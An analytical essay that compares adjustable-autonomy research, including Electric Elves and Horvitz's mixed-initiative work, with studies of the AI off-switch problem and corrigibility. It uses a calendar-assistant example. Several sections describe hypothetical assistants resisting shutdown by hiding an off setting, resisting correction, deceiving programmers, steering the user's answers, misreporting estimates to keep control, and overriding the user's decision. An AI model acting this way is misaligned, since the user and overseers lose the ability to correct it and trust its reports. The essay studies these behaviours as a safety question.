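# Adjustable Autonomy and the Off-Switch Problem When Agents May Not Share Their Users' Goals

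## Two lines of research and what each assumes about the agent

Adjustable autonomy is an arrangement in which an artificial agent's freedom to decide alone changes with the situation. Engineers and computer scientists began working on it in the late 1990s, for spacecraft, office software and teams of people and programs. Their central question is when an agent should hand a decision to a human and when it should decide for itself. The off-switch problem comes from separate research on the risks of advanced AI. It also involves control passing between a machine and a person, but it concerns an earlier step, which is whether the agent would let a human stop or correct it at all.

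Suppose a user is running late for a two o'clock meeting, and her calendar assistant, a program with access to her diary and email, can either cancel the meeting or ask her first. If it asks, she may be driving and fail to answer while five colleagues wait. If it cancels, the meeting may be one she would have dropped everything to attend. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, noting that moving a routine appointment without approval may be acceptable where cancelling an important meeting is not, and that too many requests for confirmation make an assistant less useful. The task for adjustable-autonomy researchers is to correctly weigh the risks of acting without approval against those of asking.

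Now suppose the company that makes the assistant has trained it to keep as many meetings on the calendar as possible. The user might answer "cancel it", which counts as a loss, so the assistant does better by not asking, or by asking in a way that makes "keep it" the likely reply. It also does better if she never opens the menu that turns it off. Weighing delays and interruptions more finely does not help, because the assistant would still be pursuing the wrong goal.

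### Agents, payoffs and expected utility

Both lines of research use the vocabulary of decision theory. An agent is a system that picks actions to bring about some goal. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, adds that it makes no difference what the goal is or which techniques the system uses. The agent's payoff, or utility, is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard, and a utility function assigns such a number to every outcome. Since an agent seldom knows which outcome will follow, it compares actions by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

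Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) compares the expected utility of acting with that of doing nothing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an assistant is deciding whether to cancel a user's meeting, and let p be the probability that she wants it cancelled. Cancelling is worth 1 if she does and 0 if she does not. Leaving the meeting alone is worth 1 if she wants to keep it and 0.6 if she wants it cancelled, since she can still cancel it herself. The expected utility of cancelling is then p, and that of leaving the meeting alone is 0.6p + (1 − p), or 1 − 0.4p. The two are equal when p is about 0.71, so the assistant should cancel only if p is higher than that.

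In Horvitz's method these utilities measure value for the user. If the assistant instead assigns a value of 1 to leaving any meeting on the calendar, whatever the user wants, it will not cancel a meeting unless it is certain that the user wants it cancelled, even though the formula and the evidence about the user are the same.

A Markov decision process extends the calculation to a series of choices. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The probabilities depend only on the present state, not on earlier ones. Solving the process yields a policy, a rule that gives the best action in every state, taking later consequences into account. In economics, a principal is the party on whose behalf an agent acts, as a company is for its employee. The principal's problem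 is to arrange incentives so that the agent acts in the principal's interest. The calendar assistant is an agent in this sense, and its user is the principal.

### Adjustable autonomy

NASA researchers wanted adjustable autonomy for a crewed mission to Mars. A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth and back, too long for ground staff to steer a rover on lengthy trips, and the crew would have little time to steer it themselves. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998) defines adjustable autonomy as a system's ability to change its level of autonomy while it operates. The user, another system or the system itself may make the change. The level depends on how complex a command the system can execute, how many subsystems it runs, how long it works alone, and when it overrides manual control. A rover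 that overrides a harmful command therefore counts as more autonomous than one that obeys. The crew must also be able to disable automatic control, partly or fully. Dorais and colleagues give practical reasons for this, such as calibration, battery charging and repair.

Office software raised the same question on a smaller scale. Horvitz's LookOut, a Microsoft Research program, read a user's open email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her, or filled in an appointment for her to check. Horvitz called the approach mixed-initiative, meaning that user and software work on a problem together and either may take the next step. If the user ignored a question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. One of Horvitz's design principles is that an agent should have the manners people expect of "a benevolent assistant". He had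 no need to question whether LookOut was benevolent, because it had no goals of its own and acted only on its guesses about the user's.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, extended the problem to teams. At the University of Southern California, they ran the Electric Elves system, which gave each member of a research group a software proxy called Friday that could reschedule meetings, order meals or volunteer its user for a presentation. In a team, a late answer delays everyone waiting for it. Scerri and colleagues therefore proposed transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of handovers and schedule changes, such as "ask the user, wait five minutes, then decide". They used Markov decision processes to choose among these strategies.

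They also gave the problem what they describe as its first formal definition. A team has a joint activity, such as a meeting that everyone attends on time. The agent's role in that activity requires a decision that several parties could make, usually including the agent itself. Coordination constraints tie this role to the roles of the others. The agent must choose the handovers and schedule changes that maximise the team's expected utility. They state their assumption about motives in a single clause: each entity in the team "works cooperatively on the joint activity". The agent is uncertain about when the user will reply, how good her decision will be, and even whether she has read the message, but not about what the parties are trying to achieve.

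### The off-switch problem

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the talk and also reports the objection that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself.

Omohundro gives the usual reply in his lecture. A chess robot can't play chess once it is turned off. If its utility function counts games of chess, actions that lead to shutdown score very low, so the robot will choose actions that prevent it. This doesn't require a survival instinct, and the same reasoning applies beyond chess, because staying in operation is useful for nearly any goal that an agent still has to work for.

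The incentive to resist shutdown can be large even when resistance achieves little else. Suppose the calendar assistant expects to keep 100 more meetings on the calendar if it goes on running and none if the user turns it off, and there is a one-in-ten chance that she does. It then expects to keep 90. If hiding the off setting removes the risk but takes effort that would have kept one meeting, it expects to keep 99. Almost every goal creates this incentive. The exceptions are an agent whose goal is to be off and an agent with nothing left to do. The incentive also matters only if the agent can find a way to act on it.

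Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *Corrigibility* (2015) that the trouble begins when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling its shutdown code, blocking the button or talking the programmers out of pressing it. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. A corrigible agent should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage, and build new agents only if they are corrigible too.

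Soares and colleagues apply the argument to correction as well as shutdown. Suppose an agent that maximises a utility function U learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U*. It has no reason to switch, because a future spent pursuing U* scores badly by U, and it has a reason to let the programmers believe that U and U* are the same. They argue that a penalty for deception does not remove that reason, since the agent can still gain by looking for ways to influence the programmers that the penalty does not define as deception. They then looked for a utility function under which an agent would shut down on command, neither prevent nor provoke the command, pass the same behaviour on to any agents it built, and otherwise do its normal work. They found none that met all these conditions.

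Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach with the off-switch game, a model in which a machine may act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human stop it. The machine's payoff is the human's utility, which the machine does not know exactly. The best-known explanation of why a machine might accept an off switch thus gives human and machine a shared payoff, as the work on adjustable autonomy does. But Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that programmers' errors in the machine's model of reward can remove its incentive to follow a shutdown command.

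### Four cooperative assumptions

"Cooperative" covers several properties that can fail separately. The following division into four comes from neither literature and serves the comparison between them.

- *Shared payoff.* Agent and human gain and lose by the same outcomes, even if the agent is unsure what the human values. An assistant trained to keep the calendar full lacks this property even if it reports honestly, has no stake in who decides and obeys every order. Left to itself, it keeps meetings that the user would gladly lose.
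- *Truthful reports.* The assistant wants exactly the meetings that the user wants, but tells her that a room is no longer free because it expects her to choose badly otherwise.
- *No interest in holding control for its own sake.* The assistant ranks every possible calendar as the user does, yet also gains from being the one who decides, and so holds on to a choice that she would make slightly better.
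- *Compliance once control has passed.* The assistant asks, the user answers "keep the meeting", and the assistant cancels it anyway, convinced that she has overlooked a clash.

An assistant can therefore agree with its user about how good every calendar is and still lie to her, refuse to hand over decisions or ignore an order. A shared payoff rules out such behaviour only under further conditions, such as the user choosing well. Once payoffs diverge and the agent can plan, the other three assumptions all become doubtful, because the agent can increase its own payoff by making false reports, keeping control or disobeying.

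A bad decision does not by itself show that any of the four has failed. In an early version of Electric Elves, Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralised from its training examples. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when a time-out forced it to decide alone. These agents were incompetent, but their aims did not conflict with their users'.

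A misaligned agent has a payoff that differs from its user's. The assistant trained to fill the calendar is misaligned even if it has no model of the user and simply never proposes a cancellation. A strategic agent chooses its actions and reports based on how it expects the user to respond. For example, it might ask its question late in the evening, when she tends to approve whatever she sees. A strategic agent can still share its user's payoff, as the assistant that lies about the room for her own good does.

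All of these can look to the user like the same cancelled meeting, but they need different fixes. More examples, or a better estimate of the harm a wrong cancellation does, will improve an incompetent agent but may only make a misaligned one more effective. Asking the user more often is a sound precaution against incompetence, but a weaker one against a strategic agent, because that agent also words the question. Mirsky and colleagues likewise separate reliability failures from strategic deception, and point out that selective disclosure can change a person's decision even when every disclosed fact is true.

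### Two literatures with little contact

Soares and colleagues list eight references and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list thirteen, none of them on adjustable autonomy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did look beyond work on AI risk. They discuss research on digital assistants that infer a user's hidden goal and help to reach it, and they compare their game with the principal-agent problem in economics, with the human as company and the machine as employee. In their view, the comparison is limited because an artificial agent has no inherent conflict with its principal. They say misalignment arises because nobody can specify in advance a reward function that produces the right behaviour in every situation.

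Research on adjustable autonomy also neglects work on the off-switch problem. Mirsky and colleagues wrote their chapter for a report on agentic AI by the research community around AAMAS, the conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. They describe the choice of when to "act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse, or transfer control" as an established problem in adjustable autonomy, and they fault researchers on large language models for overlooking the existing literature on agents. Their 158 references include earlier work by Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, as well as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the model on which the off-switch game builds. In that model, human and machine pursue a reward that the machine does not know at the start. The chapter does not cite Omohundro, Soares and colleagues, or the off-switch game itself. Three reference lists are a small sample of two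 fields, but each comes from a work that one would expect to cite the other field.

Mirsky and colleagues do not suggest reusing the older methods unchanged. They warn that guarantees for a particular model may break down when an agent misinterprets language, lacks relevant information or uses tools with unexpected effects, all of which can happen to an agent with good aims. The chapter treats deception separately, with remedies such as reputation systems and rules of interaction that make truthful reporting the best policy. It discusses transfer-of-control strategies elsewhere, and neither discussion covers an agent that runs such a strategy while deceiving its own user.

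## How a cooperative agent decides when to hand over a decision

In early handover rules, the choice between asking and acting is a single step in which the agent compares its options, picks one and plans no further. Horvitz's LookOut worked this way, with asking as a third option beside acting and doing nothing. Take again the assistant that should cancel a meeting only if p, the probability that the user wants it cancelled, is above about 0.71. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.9 if she wants it cancelled, slightly less than cancelling without bothering her, and 0.8 if she wants to keep it, far better than a wrong cancellation. The expected utility of asking is 0.8 + 0.1p. Asking beats leaving the meeting alone once p is above 0.4, and cancelling beats asking only once p is above about 0.89. Horvitz derives two such thresholds for the general case and notes that they depend on circumstances.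 For example, an unwanted action is worse for a user who is deep in another task, so the agent needs to be surer before it acts. The method is still used as a starting point, and a lecture by Mutlu on interaction design presents it as the foundational framework for systems that act on their own initiative.

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, also accounted for the loss caused by delay. They wanted software to decide when a new email justified interrupting the user. It would estimate how fast the message was losing value, how long she would take to check her inbox unprompted, and how disruptive an interruption would be, judging from her calendar, typing and office sounds. It should interrupt her if doing so would cause less harm than the delay. If a message loses 0.2 units of value per minute and she would otherwise open it in 30 minutes, an immediate alert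 prevents a loss of 6 units, so it is worth sending unless the interruption would cause more than 6 units of harm.

Scerri and colleagues mention two further rules. The first, which they attribute to Gunderson and Martin, is to hand over a decision whenever the agent's uncertainty is high. The second, for which they cite the Mars work of Dorais and colleagues, is to hand it over when a mistake could do serious harm. Each rule uses only part of an expected-utility calculation, so an agent following the first will ask about trivial matters, and one following the second will ask about decisions it almost never gets wrong. Neither rule covers the case where help cannot come in time. Dorais and colleagues describe a simulated arrival at Saturn in which the control system shuts down an overheating main engine. The spacecraft is then in danger of flying past the planet and is too far from Earth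 to wait for a command, so the system starts the backup engine on its own. The second rule would have it ask first, because a mistake could end the mission, but waiting for an answer would also end the mission.

If the user didn't respond, LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely she was to want help, and then withdrew. Withdrawing was safe because she could still open the calendar herself and nobody else was waiting. In a team, doing nothing also has drawbacks, and an agent that has asked a question still has to decide what to do if nobody answers.

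### The decision problem

Scerri and colleagues write their definition as a tuple, ⟨A, α, ρ, ≍, d, E⟩, where A is the agent, α is the joint activity, ρ is the agent's role in it, ≍ is the set of coordination constraints, d is the decision, and E is the set of entities that could make it. When a Friday proxy manages a meeting for its user, the joint activity α is for all the participants to attend together, the proxy's role ρ is to get its user there at the scheduled time, and the constraint ≍ is that everyone must arrive at the same time. The decision d is whether the user will attend on time, and E consists of the user and Friday.

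The agent has two kinds of action. It can transfer control of the decision to any member of E, including itself, with or without a time limit. It can also change the coordination constraints, for instance by postponing the meeting. A transfer-of-control strategy is a sequence of these actions, which ends as soon as whoever has control makes the decision. With H for the human user and D for a coordination change, the simplest strategies are:

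- A: the agent decides at once.
- H: the agent asks the user and waits for as long as she takes.
- H(5)A: the agent asks, waits up to five minutes, and then decides itself.
- HDA: the agent asks, postpones the meeting if she has not answered, and decides itself if she still does not answer.

Four quantities determine how good a strategy is. The first is decision quality, EQ(t), the expected value of a decision that a given party makes at time t. It depends on how often that party is right and how bad its mistakes are. Suppose a right decision about a meeting gains 10 and a wrong one loses 10. A user who is always right then has a decision quality of 10, and an assistant that is right four times in five has a decision quality of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If a wrong decision loses 40 instead, the assistant's decision quality falls to 0.

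The second quantity is the response probability, P(t), which is how likely the party in control is to answer at each moment. The third is the wait cost, W(t), the loss that has built up by time t because nobody has made the decision. Scerri and colleagues assume that it never falls and that it stops growing at some deadline, because all the damage has happened by then. The fourth is the effect of a coordination change, which carries a fixed penalty and moves the team further from the deadline. After a 15-minute postponement, for example, the next minute of waiting adds as much loss as it would have added 15 minutes earlier.

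Without a coordination change, the expected utility of a strategy is

EU = ∫₀^∞ P(t) · [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt

For each moment, the formula multiplies the probability that the decision comes then by the quality of that decision minus the wait cost so far, and the integral adds up the results. When control changes hands, the integral splits into one part for each holder. If the agent asks and takes control back at time T, the result is

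EU = ∫₀^T P(t) · [EQ_H(t) − W(t)] dt + (probability of no answer by T) · [EQ_A(T) − W(T)]

### A worked example

In this example, the user's decision quality is 10 and the assistant's is 6, as above, and each minute of waiting subtracts 0.5 from the decision's value. The user's response times are exponential, so her chance of answering in the next minute is the same however long she has been silent. She answers after five minutes on average when she is at her desk, and after an hour when she is away from it. Scerri and colleagues used the same averages for Electric Elves users responding to a dialog box on a workstation and a message on a Palm handheld computer, respectively. The other figures are invented.

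| Mean response time | Decide alone (A) | Ask and wait (H) | Ask, wait five minutes, then decide (H(5)A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| 60 minutes | 6 | −20 | 3.9 |

Deciding alone gives 6 whether she is at her desk or away. Asking and waiting gives 10 minus the expected wait cost, which is 2.5 if she is at her desk and 30 if she is away. Under H(5)A, she has a 63 per cent chance of answering within five minutes if she is at her desk. The average wait, cut off at five minutes, is about 3.2 minutes and costs 1.6, so the total is 0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 6 − 1.6, or about 6.9. If she is away, she has only an 8 per cent chance of answering in time, so the assistant nearly always waits five minutes and then makes the decision it could have made at the start.

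The time limit is not the best choice in either row, and changing its length does not help. If m is the mean response time in minutes, asking with a limit of T minutes is worth 6 + (4 − 0.5m)(1 − e^(−T/m)). When m is below 8, this value rises as T grows, so the assistant should wait until it gets a response. When m is above 8, the value falls as T grows, so the assistant should not ask at all.

### When the agent should take control back

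Lemma 1 of Scerri and colleagues gives the general condition. The agent should eventually take control back if, at some time t before the deadline,

expected cost of further waiting > EQ_H(t) − EQ_A(t)

The right-hand side is the quality lost if the agent decides instead of the user, which is always 4 in the example. When the user is at her desk, the assistant can expect to wait another five minutes however long it has already waited. The loss from that delay is 2.5, which is less than 4, so the assistant should never take over. When she is away, the loss from further waiting is always 30, so it should take over immediately.

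Scerri and colleagues conclude from the lemma that if the wait cost does not accelerate and the chance of a response stays constant, an agent that has given the user control should leave it with her indefinitely, even if the total cost could become large. This assumes that the agent was right to ask, as the second row of the table shows.

Time limits become useful when one of those two conditions fails. The first fails if, for example, colleagues start to gather in the meeting room and the wait cost rises from 0.5 to 1 a minute. The wait cost of another five minutes is then 5, which is more than the 4 that the user's better judgement is worth, so the assistant should decide.

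The second fails if the assistant does not know where the user is. Say there is a 90 per cent chance that she is at her desk and a 10 per cent chance that she is away. Deciding alone is still worth 6. The value of asking and waiting drops to 4.75 because of the small chance of a very long wait, but H(5)A is worth 6.6. The best time limit is about ten minutes, which gives 6.8. If she has not answered by then, the probability that she is away has risen from 10 to about 41 per cent, so a prompt answer is much less likely than at the start.

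Lemma 1 settles whether taking control back is worthwhile for the team. It doesn't settle whether the user would agree to it.

### Buying time

A coordination change, such as postponing a meeting, helps when each minute of waiting would otherwise cause a greater loss than the last. If waiting always lost 0.5 a minute, postponing would achieve nothing. Suppose instead that waiting loses 0.1 a minute until the meeting begins and 2 a minute once people are sitting in the room. The starting time has come, and the user, whose mean response time is five minutes, hasn't answered. Counting only what happens from now on, deciding alone is worth 6 and waiting is worth 10 − 2 × 5 = 0. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes reduces the value by 1 but gives the assistant a 95 per cent chance of getting her answer before the new starting time. If the assistant postpones, then decides itself if she still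 hasn't answered by the new starting time, the strategy is worth about 8.3.

Under Lemma 2, the agent should include a change that gives the user more time only if the expected saving in wait costs exceeds the cost of the change. In the exponential case that Scerri and colleagues plot, the benefit is greatest when the chance of a response is neither very low nor very high, because extra time makes little difference if the user is unlikely to answer or is about to answer anyway.

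No fixed number of changes is best in every case (Lemma 3). For any number, some combination of qualities, response times and wait costs makes exactly that many optimal. In a particular case, though, the number of useful changes is limited. Each further postponement of a meeting annoys the participants more than the last, and once one postponement has slowed the growth of the wait cost, the next has less left to save. In some settings the best strategy is A or H alone, even in a team.

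### Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues developed this model after a simpler method failed. The first Fridays learned from examples, as CAP, an earlier meeting scheduler, had done successfully. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen features of the situation and asked the user what she wanted done. It used these records to build a decision tree, a set of branching rules that selects an action. It also asked whether she would want it to make such decisions alone in future, and used her answers to build a second tree for choosing between asking and acting.

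The first tests were promising. But when the second tree indicated that Friday should ask, it asked and then waited indefinitely, which is strategy H. Colleagues wasted time in the meeting room because the missing user's Friday sent no word. The researchers therefore added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself, changing the strategy from H to H(5)A. In continuous use, this version led to four failures that Scerri and colleagues describe as dramatic. Two were the wrongly cancelled meetings, Tambe's with the division director and the group's weekly research meeting. In the third, a Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. In the fourth, Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he was unwilling to give. It had overgeneralised from a few examples and then run out of time waiting for him.

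The model explains why Friday's fixed five-minute limit did well on some decisions and badly on others. In the worked example, when the user is at her desk, H(5)A is worth 6.9, only about 0.6 less than waiting for her. If a wrong cancellation loses 40 instead of 10, the assistant's quality falls to 0. H(5)A then falls to 4.7, because the assistant still has a 37 per cent chance of making the decision, while waiting is still worth 7.5.

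The 50 delays had a different cause. Friday applied a learned rule correctly each time, but the rule ignored the nuisance to the other participants, and Friday did not plan far enough ahead to see that one long delay would be better. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a month-long trial of present-day assistants that led its organisers to a related question: what happens when agents that each serve their own user faithfully strain the whole community's attention and resources?

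#### The replacement

The second version of Friday used a Markov decision process with about 2,800 states for each meeting. A state records who has control of the decision, whether the user has replied, where she is, and how much time remains before the meeting, among other things. Friday can ask her, wait, postpone or cancel the meeting, or announce that she will or will not attend. The reward rises if the meeting takes place, and rises further if the user is there. It falls if the others have to wait, if Friday moves the meeting, or if Friday has to contact the user, with a larger penalty for a message to her mobile phone than for a dialog box on her screen. A fourth postponement carries an infinite penalty.

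Friday's plan covers every state, so Friday can change strategy when the user leaves her office. For one class of meetings, it would ask her, wait, and then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes without consulting her again. The earlier mistakes now scored badly because one long delay had a higher expected utility than several short ones, and the large penalty for a wrong cancellation made it better to ask first.

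Ten members of the research group used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000. The agents ran day and night and monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes without asking. The system also held auctions to choose speakers for the group's research meetings. The software picked the speaker in five of seven auctions, and a person intervened in the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

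Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated any of the four failures. Its remaining errors were usually small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. This is good evidence that planning with costs worked better in that office than the decision trees had, but weaker evidence that the decisions were the best available. Scerri and colleagues do not claim that they were, and say that the subjectivity of user feedback makes this hard to determine. The users were also members of the research group, and no comparable group worked without the system over the same months.

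The agents had side effects that the reward did not include. Users felt they had less privacy because Friday tracked their location and posted it on a web page. Some began arriving a minute or two early so that Friday would not treat them as late and delay the meeting. According to the project's retrospective, *Electric Elves* (2008), the project was originally about coordination among software agents, and the researchers had not anticipated the problems of adjustable autonomy, privacy and office social norms.

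#### Expected utilities for different meetings

Scerri and colleagues checked the model against the system by calculating the expected utility of four strategies in six situations and comparing these values with the decision process's choices. The table gives their results, where H stands for the user.

| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA | Chosen by the decision process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
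| Small, active participant: in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small, active participant: away from department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Small, active participant: at meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large, passive participant: in office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large, passive participant: away from department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
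| Large, passive participant: at meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

The process chose a strategy with the highest calculated value in every row, apart from the postponements at the start, which the simpler model leaves out. Asking and then taking control back beat deciding alone in five of the six situations and tied with it in the sixth. Waiting indefinitely was always by far the worst.

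The enormous losses under H come from the assumption that wait costs grow exponentially. No missed meeting is 10¹⁷ times as bad as anything else in the table. In the earlier example, which used a steady wait cost, H was the best choice for a user at her desk. Scerri and colleagues built the decision process from the same model, so the agreement between the last column and the others confirms only that they implemented the model faithfully. Their estimates of qualities and costs could still be wrong.

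The auctions provided a more practical test. Their circumstances varied little from week to week, so a single fixed strategy should be enough. The researchers wrote a three-line program for HA as a replacement for the decision process and ran both on the logs of three auctions. The short program would have closed them with 26, 20 and 23 per cent of the available time left, and the full process closed them with 25, 14 and 29 per cent left.

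### Results beyond one office

Scerri and colleagues also tested whether strategies with several steps were useful outside Electric Elves. They generated random groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers who varied in decision quality and response time. Each group included an agent that could answer instantly but made the worst decisions. In 70 per cent of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once.

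The best strategy depended on how fast wait costs grew. When they grew very slowly, it was usually best to give the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. When they grew fast, it was usually best to give that party a brief chance and then let the agent that could decide instantly do so. Longer strategies, with several transfers and postponements, were best mainly at growth rates in between. The 70 per cent figure is therefore specific to the ranges from which the researchers drew their numbers and to wait costs that grow exponentially, the condition under which taking control back is most useful.

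In a second set of experiments, Scerri and colleagues returned to Friday's meeting process, varied one penalty at a time, and counted the states in which the best action was to ask the user. As they expected, Friday asked less as the penalty for asking increased. As the penalty for rescheduling increased, however, the number of these states rose and then fell. When that penalty is low, mistakes do little harm, so Friday can decide alone. When it is very high, Friday can be confident that it should leave the meeting where it is. In the middle range, the right answer is unclear enough to make the user's opinion worth having.

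As keeping colleagues waiting became more harmful, Friday again asked more often and then less often, but for another reason. When waiting did little harm, Friday seldom asked because its own decisions were good enough. It also seldom asked when waiting did great harm, because it could not risk a slow reply, even though its own decisions were poor. An observer who only counts an agent's questions therefore cannot tell whether it seldom asks because its decisions are easy or because it is making hard ones under pressure.

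The model also fits some results from robotics. Goodrich and colleagues measured how well remotely operated robots performed as their operators paid them less attention, using four control systems that gave the robot different amounts of freedom. Robots with more freedom lost less performance. After the experiment, Scerri and colleagues represented each control system as a strategy and obtained curves with a similar shape, but the match does not extend to the numbers.

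### Where the cooperative assumptions enter the formula

The payoff is shared because EQ and W both measure value to the team, and the agent chooses the strategy that scores highest on that measure. This can already put some people's interests ahead of others', since Friday might report its user absent to save her colleagues' time. An assistant trained to keep the calendar full could use the same integral with different values for EQ and W. It would rate its own decisions as perfect because it always keeps meetings, and the user's as worse because she sometimes cancels them, so it would never ask her.

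The calculation assumes that whoever supplies its numbers reports them truthfully. In Electric Elves, the designers estimated response times and decision qualities, and Friday used the user's location to estimate how likely she was to be late. Scerri and colleagues say that the agent will select the best strategy if the designer has correct models of these quantities. They also assume that the user's answers are correct. Suppose the assistant supplies the estimates instead. When the user is at her desk, asking is best as long as the assistant's own decision quality is below 7.5. If the assistant reports 8 when the truth is 6, the calculation favours deciding alone, and the user loses 1.5. Falsely reporting that she takes more than eight minutes on average to answer has the same effect.

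The formula does not reward the agent for making the decision itself. If the assistant gained more than 1.5 from holding control, it would stop asking a user at her desk, even though it valued every calendar as she does. Friday's reward includes a penalty for contacting the user, which also discourages asking. The penalty is meant to spare her interruptions, but if it is set too high, the agent will behave exactly as if it were rewarded for holding control.

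Once the user answers, the formula counts the full quality of her decision, assuming that the agent carries it out. If an assistant asks, waits for her answer and then does what it would have done anyway, she gets 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, less than if it had never asked. The agent also runs the strategy itself. In H(5)A, it sends the question, keeps the time and decides when the five minutes are over. Users of Electric Elves could forbid particular actions, but Friday's own planning software applied the ban.

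## How the off-switch game turns handing over into a question of incentives

A Friday proxy hands a decision to its user whenever its calculation favours doing so, because its designers built it to follow that calculation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a machine that could keep the human out of the decision, by disabling its off switch or in some other way, and calculate whether the machine would gain anything by doing so.

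### Moves and payoffs

The off-switch game has two players, a robot and a human, who stand for any machine and the person overseeing it. The robot moves first and is considering one action. It can take the action immediately, which gives the human no chance to intervene. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write these moves as a, s and w(a), respectively.

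The action is worth U to the human, and a robot that is off is worth 0. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. She can't remove that uncertainty by stating her preferences in full, because people in the model can't write down their own utility function correctly. Each entry in the table is the payoff to both players.

| Robot's move | If she would switch it off | If she would let it go ahead |
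|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the calendar assistant could accept an invitation to a weekly meeting on its user's behalf. The meeting has a 0.8 probability of being worth 10 to her and a 0.2 probability of displacing something important, which would make it worth −30. Accepting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and ignoring the invitation is worth 0. If the assistant instead proposes the meeting to a rational user, meaning one who accepts exactly when the meeting is good for her, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

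Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the incentive to defer as the value of proposing minus the value of the robot's best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here E is the robot's expectation, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action when it is worth U to her. In the example, Δ is 8 − 2 = 6.

By their Theorem 1, if the human is rational, Δ is never negative, whatever the robot believes. It is positive if the robot thinks the action might help her but might also harm her. The proof uses the fact that Δ is the smaller of two amounts, neither of which can be negative if she decides correctly. One is the expected harm she prevents, compared with acting at once, which is 0.2 × 30 = 6 in the example. The other is the expected benefit she allows, compared with switching off, which is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

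The theorem holds even for a very confident robot, although the incentive shrinks. If the chance of the bad outcome were one in a thousand, Δ would be 0.03. The assistant would still do slightly better by asking, as long as asking caused her almost no trouble.

### The human's answer as information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a standard result about the value of information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, traces that result to a 1967 proof by I. J. Good that an agent which can learn something for free before choosing never expects to do worse by learning it. If the assistant could look up whether the meeting would be good for its user, it would accept in the good cases, ignore the invitation in the bad ones, and expect 8 instead of 2. The look-up would therefore be worth 6. A rational user's answer is worth the same, because it also reveals whether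 the meeting is worth having. It doesn't reveal how good the meeting would be, but the assistant doesn't need to know that to choose.

A random interruption has no such value. If a faulty network blocked one proposal in five regardless of merit, proposing would be worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, less than the 2 the assistant could expect from accepting the meeting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give lightning as an example of a stop that provides the robot with no information about U. They also point out that an agent in an ordinary Markov decision process can replace its uncertainty about the reward with the average reward and behave exactly the same. In the off-switch game, uncertainty changes behaviour because the agent can learn about the reward from what the human does.

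Good's theorem holds only under certain conditions, and Neth doubts that AI agents will always meet them. The agent must maximise expected utility, and it must be certain that it will revise its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. Designers may prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such agents sometimes do better by their own standard if they avoid information that could mislead them. Applying the standard rule exactly also takes too much computation for most realistic problems. Neth shows that if an agent has any chance of revising its beliefs wrongly, there is some situation in which it should decline free information. These objections undermine a guarantee for every possible agent and situation, but they don't show how often a well-built assistant would refuse to ask.

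### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the user errs at a rate e in either case, refusing a good meeting or accepting a bad one. Proposing is then worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 30 = 8 − 14e

Consulting the user is worth more than the 2 from acting at once as long as e, the user's error rate, is below about 0.43. The assistant should therefore consult even a user who is wrong two times in five. It can tolerate that many errors because it is quite unsure itself and a bad meeting would do a lot of damage.

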